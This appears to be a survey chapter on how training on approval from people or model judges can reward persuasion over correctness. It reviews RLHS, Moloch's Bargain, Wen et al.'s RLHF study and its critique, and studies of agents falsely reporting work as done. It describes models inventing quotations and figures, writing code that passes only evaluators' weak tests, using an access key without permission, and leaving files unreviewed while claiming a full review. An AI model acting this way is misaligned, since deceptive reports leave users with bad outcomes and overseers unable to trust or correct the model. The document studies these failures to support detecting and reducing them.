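A customer who rates a shop before using the product is partly rating a forecast. Let *b* be the customer's belief, after the conversation, that a cheap television has the required feature, and *q* the true chance that it does. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, then

$$\text{expected benefit} = 2b - 1, \qquad \text{actual average benefit} = 2q - 1$$

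The assistant's words can change *b* but not *q*. If *q* is 0.3 and the assistant admits this, the customer expects to lose by buying, so they buy nothing and score 0. If the assistant persuades them that the chance is 0.95, they buy and expect a benefit of 0.9, although the true average is −0.4. The false assurance therefore earns a higher rating than the honest answer when customers rate the benefit they expect, but a lower one on average when they rate the outcome.

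Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this by changing when the simulated customer gave feedback. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer decides what to buy from each shop, if anything.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
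4. The customer says which shop gave the better service.
5. An algorithm trains the assistant on 10,000 of these choices.

With immediate feedback, the customer skips step 3 and chooses between the shops. In the main version of RLHS, customers learn only about the product they bought. The world model's input leaves out the conversation, because a persuasive assistant might otherwise bias the model as well as mislead the customer.

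As Llama-2-7b was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their benefit fell. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average benefit ended at −0.71, so most customers must have bought something unsuitable. The assistant trained with hindsight scored lower on satisfaction, at 0.41, but its customers' average benefit was 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered benefit when the researchers trained Llama-3-8b to recommend restaurants and online courses, and hindsight again increased benefit.

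### What people thought of the two assistants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Each participant had an assigned requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

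| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (products returned) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome. A company that compared them in an A/B test using only these ratings would have found no reason to prefer either, even though customers of the assistant trained without hindsight would have been better off on average buying nothing. The early ratings correlated significantly with the customer's actual benefit only for the assistant trained with hindsight, so an honest assistant also made these ratings more informative.

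The near tie suggests that a company could make its assistant more honest without losing much approval. But the participants spent no money and chose from a few prepared questions, and the study covered only ten scenarios. It also didn't include the original Llama-3-8b, so it can't show whether immediate feedback had made the assistant worse for real people; the evidence for that comes from the simulated customers.

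### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In a market, a seller needs customers to prefer its message to a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that audiences would prefer to competing ones. The title is their name for competitive success that reduces honesty and safety.

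GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. It read two messages and chose the one each character would buy from, vote for or like. It could not see the product description, biography or news article the messages were based on. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message that most characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to their sources.

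The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first number in each pair is how far above 50 per cent the trained model scored when its messages competed with the untrained model's, so a "6.3 per cent increase in sales" means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time. The second number is a relative increase, usually from a low starting rate.

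Only the social media pair comes from a single training run. The 6.3 per cent figure comes from a Llama run in which deceptive pitches rose by 5.7 per cent, and the 14 per cent figure comes from another Llama run. The election pair combines Llama's vote share with Qwen's disinformation. The table gives matching figures for models trained with text feedback.

| Task and model | How often the audience chose the trained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training | Relative change |
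|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

GPT-4o flagged sales messages for deceptive or unfair practices. In the other two tasks, it flagged any figure that wasn't in the source as disinformation. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

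The sales result is very weak. Each test used 1,024 products, so the 14 per cent rise is from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks the rate didn't change after training. The increase in invented figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is much clearer and appeared in every check. But Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training, even though the simulated readers liked them more.

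El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches and populist language again became more common on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not. Training to win an audience can therefore make a model less truthful, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to measure a pitch's appeal, but it doesn't show how real customers would react if they discovered that a claim was false. El and Zou note that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

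### When hindsight comes too late or shows too little

Hindsight should help most with the sales pitches. One pitch described a watch's protective case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A buyer could check the material when the parcel arrived. A voter may wait years to see what a candidate does, and will then find it hard to tell which results the candidate caused. Someone who reads that a bomb killed 80 people will probably never learn that the source gave a different figure.

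Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as hindsight covers a longer period. Their proof gives later consequences less weight, multiplying by a factor γ below 1 at each step. Hindsight over N steps can still miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two courses of action. If γ is 0.99 per day, a month of hindsight can miss up to 73 per cent of that difference, and a year up to 2.5 per cent. One step may be enough in a shop, where the main consequence is whether the product has the feature, but it would not be enough for advice about a career or a marriage.

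Customers can also be satisfied with a poor outcome if they never see the alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Two models had adjustable racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks were adjustable. They had no reason to give a bad rating because they never learned that a suitable model cost $180 less. Showing customers the facts about every option would expose this, but outside a simulated shop there may be nobody who has those facts.

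The simulation can be wrong, but it can help without being very accurate. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation because its words cannot affect the predicted outcome. This protects against persuasion, but the assistant could still learn to exploit a consistent error. If the world model always predicted that cheap batteries would last for years, training would reward the assistant for recommending them because the simulated customers would remain satisfied.

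## Training that made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators

The customers and travellers whose ratings trained these assistants were language models that had no access to the facts they needed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators who could check answers by reading the passage a question was about or running the program they were judging. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but afterwards the evaluators accepted wrong answers much more often.

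### Correctness, human judgement and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness, written $R^{*}$, is what the developer wants. It is 1 if the model chose the right answer or if its program passes every available test, and 0 otherwise. Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for that person's verdict, used because asking people about every response would cost too much.

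Training increases only the training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, and the developer relies on human evaluation, $R^{\text{human}}$, to check that the quality it actually wants, $R^{*}$, has risen too. Like OpenAI's A/B test, this check fails if it shares a weakness with the training reward, such as overrating confident arguments full of quotations.

### The tasks and the evaluators

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model built on Llama-2-7B had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was task-specific and was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The other was general and was trained on about 38,700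 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

The model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a coding benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how evaluators worked in a pilot study and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests for its problem, regardless of how it did on the rest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

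Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers had already dismissed applicants who were careless or agreed with everything. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset and didn't tell evaluators whether a response came from before or after training. Evaluators rated their confidence that each response was correct on a five-step scale, and any rating above 50 per cent counted as approval.

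### How often evaluators were wrong

Correctness barely moved in any of the three runs. The table shows what happened to the evaluators' verdicts.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

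The false positive rate covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each run.

Approval and error together show more than either does alone. Let *a* be the share of responses that are correct, *F* the false positive rate and *M* the share of correct responses that evaluators reject. Then

$$\text{approval} = (1-a)F + a(1-M), \qquad \text{error} = (1-a)F + aM$$

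On the questions, *a* was about one half throughout, so the change in *F* equals the rise in error plus the rise in approval, and the change in *M* equals the rise in error minus the rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 22 points more often and rejected right ones about 10 points more often. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting, and their judgments were less accurate than coin tosses. With the general reward, *F* rose by about 17 points and *M* hardly changed.

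The error rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76 per cent in the general run and 90 per cent in the programming run, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the overall increase. Evaluators did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and after the model's training they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

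The best evidence that the reward was responsible comes from a control in which Wen and colleagues trained the same models on $R^{*}$ instead and had people judge 160 of the tasks. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. Part of this difference on the questions arose because training on $R^{*}$ didn't reward good arguments, so the arguments were often weak and evaluators said they were unsure.

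### How the wrong answers became convincing

The question-answering model had also invented evidence before training, but often so badly that evaluators noticed. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The original model argued for the wrong option in general terms, while the trained model supported the same option with made-up quotations that included figures for the gains to national economies. An evaluator approved the trained model's answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to settle the question.

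In other cases the trained model used real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or aliens. Both the original and trained models wrongly chose aliens. An evaluator noticed that the original model's quotation did not support its answer, but thought the trained model had given "the evidence needed". The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, the model might begin an argument by defending option A and end by defending B, which revealed the error.

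Incorrect programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's. If the evaluator had instead drawn three tests at random from the benchmark, a program with that pass rate would have had about a 2 per cent chance of passing all three. It passed the evaluator's tests because people write easy tests, and training had rewarded passing them.

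The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one problem, the program had to work out whether a cinema clerk could give everyone in a queue the right change. The original model's program contained a line that could look up a position before the start of the list, and evaluators spotted it quickly. The trained model's program had no such line. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it even though it was wrong.

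Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe did little better than guessing on the newly trained model. Training can favour a faulty program even if the model does not represent it as faulty, so the probe may have had nothing to detect.

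### Whether the model could have known the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question model usually did not receive the whole passage, though a reader of the original paper would assume it did. They had meant to build on the experiment, and noticed that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of questions. The starting model had already answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time.

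The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of them as lacking the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy rarely had enough information to identify the right option, and its reward did not depend on whether its answer was right, but it could still get a higher reward by arguing better.

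Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, which was trained on human preferences. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Next they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training then raised the new model's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

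They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. But even if evaluators still accepted 70 per cent of them, about 20 per cent of all answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with 35 per cent for a model that is right half the time.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. This run does not support that, because the pattern disappeared while the text was still missing, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues also count a run as a failure only if accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval had risen without a matching gain in correctness.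 Testing that claim again would require human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had designed the reward models to be flawed and had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, but had not prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that the leading companies can afford to avoid this but many others cannot.

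This is a fair defence of the reward model, up to a point. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read an average passage, and the evaluators had three. But evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. A table in the original paper's appendix shows that the reward model's inputs left out the passage, but the main text never discusses the omission. The defence is weaker for the policy, because the evaluators' lack of time is no reason to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer. The paper had presented its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, and a commenter on the forum page noted that later papers had cited it as a natural example.

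The question-answering results are therefore evidence about a narrower case, where a model cannot find the answer and its raters cannot check it. This can happen in practice when a question is beyond the model's ability, but a competent developer would not train a model this way to answer questions about a document.

### The time limits and the two easy tests

The programming result has fewer hidden problems. The experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain part of the effect, but they did not retrain the model to find out. With only ten evaluators, the statistical evidence is also weaker than for the question results (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of those).

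The reward was deliberately weak. A developer with 34 tests for a problem would be unlikely to reward a program for passing only the two easiest. The experiment is more useful as a simulation of a hurried human tester, and the correlations suggest that it was a reasonable one. Its main finding is that the programs also passed tests written by people who had played no part in training. This should worry developers whose raters check code this way, but it provides little evidence about developers who test thoroughly.

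The time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain why evaluators got worse, though they may have affected how much worse they got. Given an hour, an evaluator might have found the invented quotations and written harder tests. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill. They note that people who rate chatbots on public sites often spend only about a minute on each comparison.

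### Later experiments with models as judges

Much of the later work uses a language model as the evaluator. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model judged each answer without seeing the correct one. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the share of answers judged correct rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, acceptance did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly. Only the reward differed, so the comparison is good evidence that rewarding the model's verdicts caused the inflation.

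Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. In the notation used above, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)F - aM \leq 1 - a$$

so a model that is usually right leaves little room for it. When the model could reason and was right about 84 per cent of the time, the gap was only about 9 points. This fits what Chandna and colleagues found when they gave the model the passage. It also suggests that a more capable model will mislead its judges mainly on the tasks it still finds hard.

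Using a stronger judge or several judges did not solve the problem. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 77 per cent afterwards. Even when three judges from different developers had to agree, they accepted 55 per cent. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's reduced false positives from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this protects a developer only where the judge can do the task itself, and people want help from AI partly with tasks they cannot do.

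*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In a test based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, a model facing a stubborn listener made about one fabricated claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. A reward for changing minds is more extreme than a reward for approval, but the model learned a method similar to the one Wen and colleagues had seen.

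### Giving evaluators help

If evaluators miss errors, another model might point them out. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the result promising but mixed, because CriticGPT did better than individual people, while people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. People may defer to an assistant when it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a finding that raters avoid this if they see the assistant's evidence but not its verdict.

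In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers on code and logic puzzles. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers of Opus 4.6. Adding a critic reduced the judges' false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism for itself. After the first critique, further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

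The best recent evidence on human evaluators comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across its experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who questioned a single copy arguing for one side, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Questioning a single copy is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which nobody argues against the response.

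Nobody had trained those debaters to win, so the experiment can't show whether debate still helps once the debaters have learned what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) addresses this for training where a model supplies the judgements. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training makes a model exploit its judge's mistakes less than standard training does. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

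## Agents that report unfinished work as done

The people who judged programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run them, but someone who gives an agent hours of work often has only its final message to go by. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), an essay about his own use of agents. He had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers. When he asked the agent about it, he found that the agent had already detected it.

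### Claims of success in failed tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents that fail a task end by claiming it is done. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. After each conversation, a program checks whether the company's records are correct. Of the 9,876 conversations Advani collected from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 1,730 failed the check.

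Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 cases the agent reported a completed action, such as a refund that "has been processed". In another 753 it said it could not do the task, transferred the customer to a person or asked whether to go ahead. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of wording or neither.

| Customers of | Conversations | Failures | False success, as a share of failures | False success, as a share of all conversations |
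|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change anything. The phone company's customers could also operate their own devices, so they could see whether a repair had worked. This may explain why false success was so rare there. A customer who says the phone still has no signal gives the agent a reason not to claim the repair worked. But Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind, with 15 false successes, and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

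The method also counts some honest mistakes as false successes. These could include an agent that issued a refund correctly but missed the customer's second request, or one that changed the wrong booking and reported the change. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 per cent of them, but they were checking what the message claimed, not whether the agent had reason to know the claim was false.

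For a second test, Advani used existing records from AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of each task, the agent files a status of "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among 1,879 failed tasks with a filed status, the agent had filed "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 per cent. This figure excludes two of the four agent designs, which always filed "success", and agents that stopped without filing anything. The agents ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

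Among newer models tested on tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in its false claims of success it mostly used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, not to check whether it had.

### What a model judge would reward

Companies often use a language model to read an agent's record and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, with several different prompts, on a mixture of false and genuine successes. A judge's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed from the record, scored 64 per cent. The same judge scored 63 per cent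 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen.

Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is complete. Three of the judges rated conversations with confident claims as more complete, by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. But this can be only part of the explanation, because removing the last message raised Sonnet's result only from 58 to 64 per cent and made another judge slightly worse.

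When Advani paired false claims of success with honest admissions of failure, the judges rated the false claim as more complete in 70 to 82 per cent of pairs. The formula that turns raters' choices into rewards would give the false claim about 0.8 to 1.5 points more than the admission. With that difference in reward and an optimisation pressure of β = 1, an agent that claimed success in 20 per cent of its failures before training would do so in 37 to 53 per cent afterwards. This is only an illustration, because the judges were comparing reports on different tasks and Advani did not train any agent on their verdicts.

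A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise words that tend to accompany a false success, did better than the judges. When it could flag a tenth of the conversations for a person to check, it found 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best judge found 13 per cent. Half of its flags were false alarms. It would also make a poor source of reward, since an agent could avoid detection by changing its wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, both the program and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of cases.

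### Reviews that skipped some of the files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied only whether agents misreport their work, which is a separate question from whether they fail at the task. By their definition, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a degree of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, such as saying that it read a file it never opened. An agent can overclaim even when its work is good, and the definition doesn't require guessing what the agent intended.

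The researchers gave agents five jobs, each of which involved reviewing a collection of files small enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The jobs were planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and three code reviews. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, and the researchers did not break any tools or press the agent to finish quickly. They ran eight commercial models in their developers' own coding tools and four open models in Claude Code, usually 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

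A file counted as covered if any tool's output had shown the agent one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had covered. The table shows what the agents said about the files they missed.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
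|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs that missed a file. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claimed a full review or didn't mention the missed files, and 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the missed files, so its ranking depends on whether omissions count as misleading. There is a good case for counting them, because the agents were asked in the prompt how they scoped their work.

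The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 per cent, but someone reading their reports would know to look again.

Most users would probably see lower rates than these. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

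### Ordinary coding sessions

Tang and colleagues looked for misreporting in 20,574 real work sessions with coding agents. In another study of real work, Smyth and colleagues reported that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour they found.

In the other study, Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent. A false report counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model had to argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether it should stand. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a product's design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned a blank answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice and recorded it as the user's. It saved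 the list as a record of the user's decisions, and the user then asked where the answers had come from.

These percentages seem to disagree wildly, but each is a share of something different.

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and shop | Closing messages claiming success | Failed tasks | 45–48% |
| Advani, AppWorld | A filed status of "success" | Failed tasks with a filed status | 75.8% |
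| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that denied or left out a gap | Reviews that missed a file | 80.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | Episodes of misaligned behaviour | 22.58% |
| The 8,600 sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | All sessions | about 2% |

Some of them can be put on a common footing. For any set of tasks,

$$\text{misreported tasks} = \text{share left unfinished} \times \text{share of those reported as done}$$

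Across tau2-bench, agents failed 17.5 per cent of tasks and claimed success in 35.6 per cent of those failures, so about 6 per cent of all conversations ended with a false claim of success. In the file reviews, the equivalent share was 55 per cent. Tang and colleagues' figure can't be converted to a share of all sessions without knowing how many episodes they found. If they found 1,000, inaccurate self-reports occurred in at most 1.1 per cent of sessions, and if they found 10,000, in at most 11 per cent.

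A user may care more about how often a report of success is false. Even if every agent that succeeded on tau2-bench said so, at least 7 per cent of the claims of success would have been false. In the file reviews, more than half of the claims to have covered everything were false. So a claim of completion is much weaker evidence on a long, tedious job than on a short one, though the two tests also used different models and counted different things as false.

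The rate in real sessions is lower partly because much everyday work is easy and users often watch it happen. The rate also leaves out milder cases. A judge can miss a skipped step that the agent's report doesn't mention, because noticing it requires working through the whole record and knowing that the step was required.

### The invented earnings figures

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. In one, an internal model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It searched for the figures, at one point using an access key without permission, but did not find them. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that the model then made up the figures and presented them as facts from a legitimate source.

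A developer could have shown the evaluator an error message for the failed bookings, but there was none for the invented figure. The reader would have seen a plausible number with a source attached, and could have discovered that it was invented only by looking for it in that source.

Another of the six incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that people can use. During training, it wrote notes for its own later use with instructions to hide mistakes from users. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that some of the notes also included instructions to invent missing data and hide mismatches between versions of source material. Written instructions like these are harder to explain as a slip than a single wrong figure.

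The incidents do not show how often any of this happens. All six cases in *OpenAI discloses six cases of its models hiding mistakes* (Constantin, 2026) involved unreleased research models or training runs. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the press accounts do not explain how it had rewarded the model that invented the earnings figures.

### Developers' own assessments

Developers now look for false reports before they release a model. Smyth and colleagues point out that the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which describe the company's tests, include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company saw in coding work.

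Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less honest about their work than he would have expected from their system cards. He attributes the difference partly to the long, difficult tasks he gives them with little supervision, and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own tests. He also suspects that commercial incentives play a part. A fixed set of test tasks gets easier as models improve, while users move on to harder ones, so a falling rate of false reports in tests may not mean that users see fewer of them. In April 2026 he nevertheless thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year for work like his.

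### Whether reward is the cause

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mainly from how developers grade work that is hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts of a task where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how this could happen. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running, so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not. A grader that ran the tests and read the summary might well have approved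 the work.

The example fits the theory but can't confirm it. Greenblatt was describing his experience with finished models, mostly these two, and he presents the cause as his best guess. Some of Advani's results also seem to conflict with the theory. If false reports come from work that is hard to do or check, they should be most common on the hardest tasks. In AppWorld, agents reported 88 per cent of their failures as successes at the easiest level and 70 per cent at the hardest. But these percentages cover only failures, and an agent that fails an easy task has often stopped too soon to notice anything wrong. On the easiest tasks, the agents that claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure had made 37.

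Another explanation is that agents lose track of their work. On a long job, the early instructions and results may drop out of the context window or survive only in a summary, so an agent could sincerely report finishing a job it has partly forgotten. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it ran out of room in the window. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and he credits most of the improvement to the larger window. But forgetting can't explain every case, because Smyth and colleagues' collections fitted in the window, and Greenblatt's agents usually gave the right answer as soon as he asked whether they had followed all the instructions. Even the tendency to declare a job finished as room runs out could come from reward, if running out during training meant failing the task.

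Agents may also repeat what other agents tell them. Greenblatt used separate agents to review finished work and found that a persuasive write-up could fool them, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues did 1,200 further runs in which they either required six models to use subagents or forbade it. With subagents, more reviews covered every file. But among the incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100 per cent for the GPT models. Agents working alone also misreported their work.

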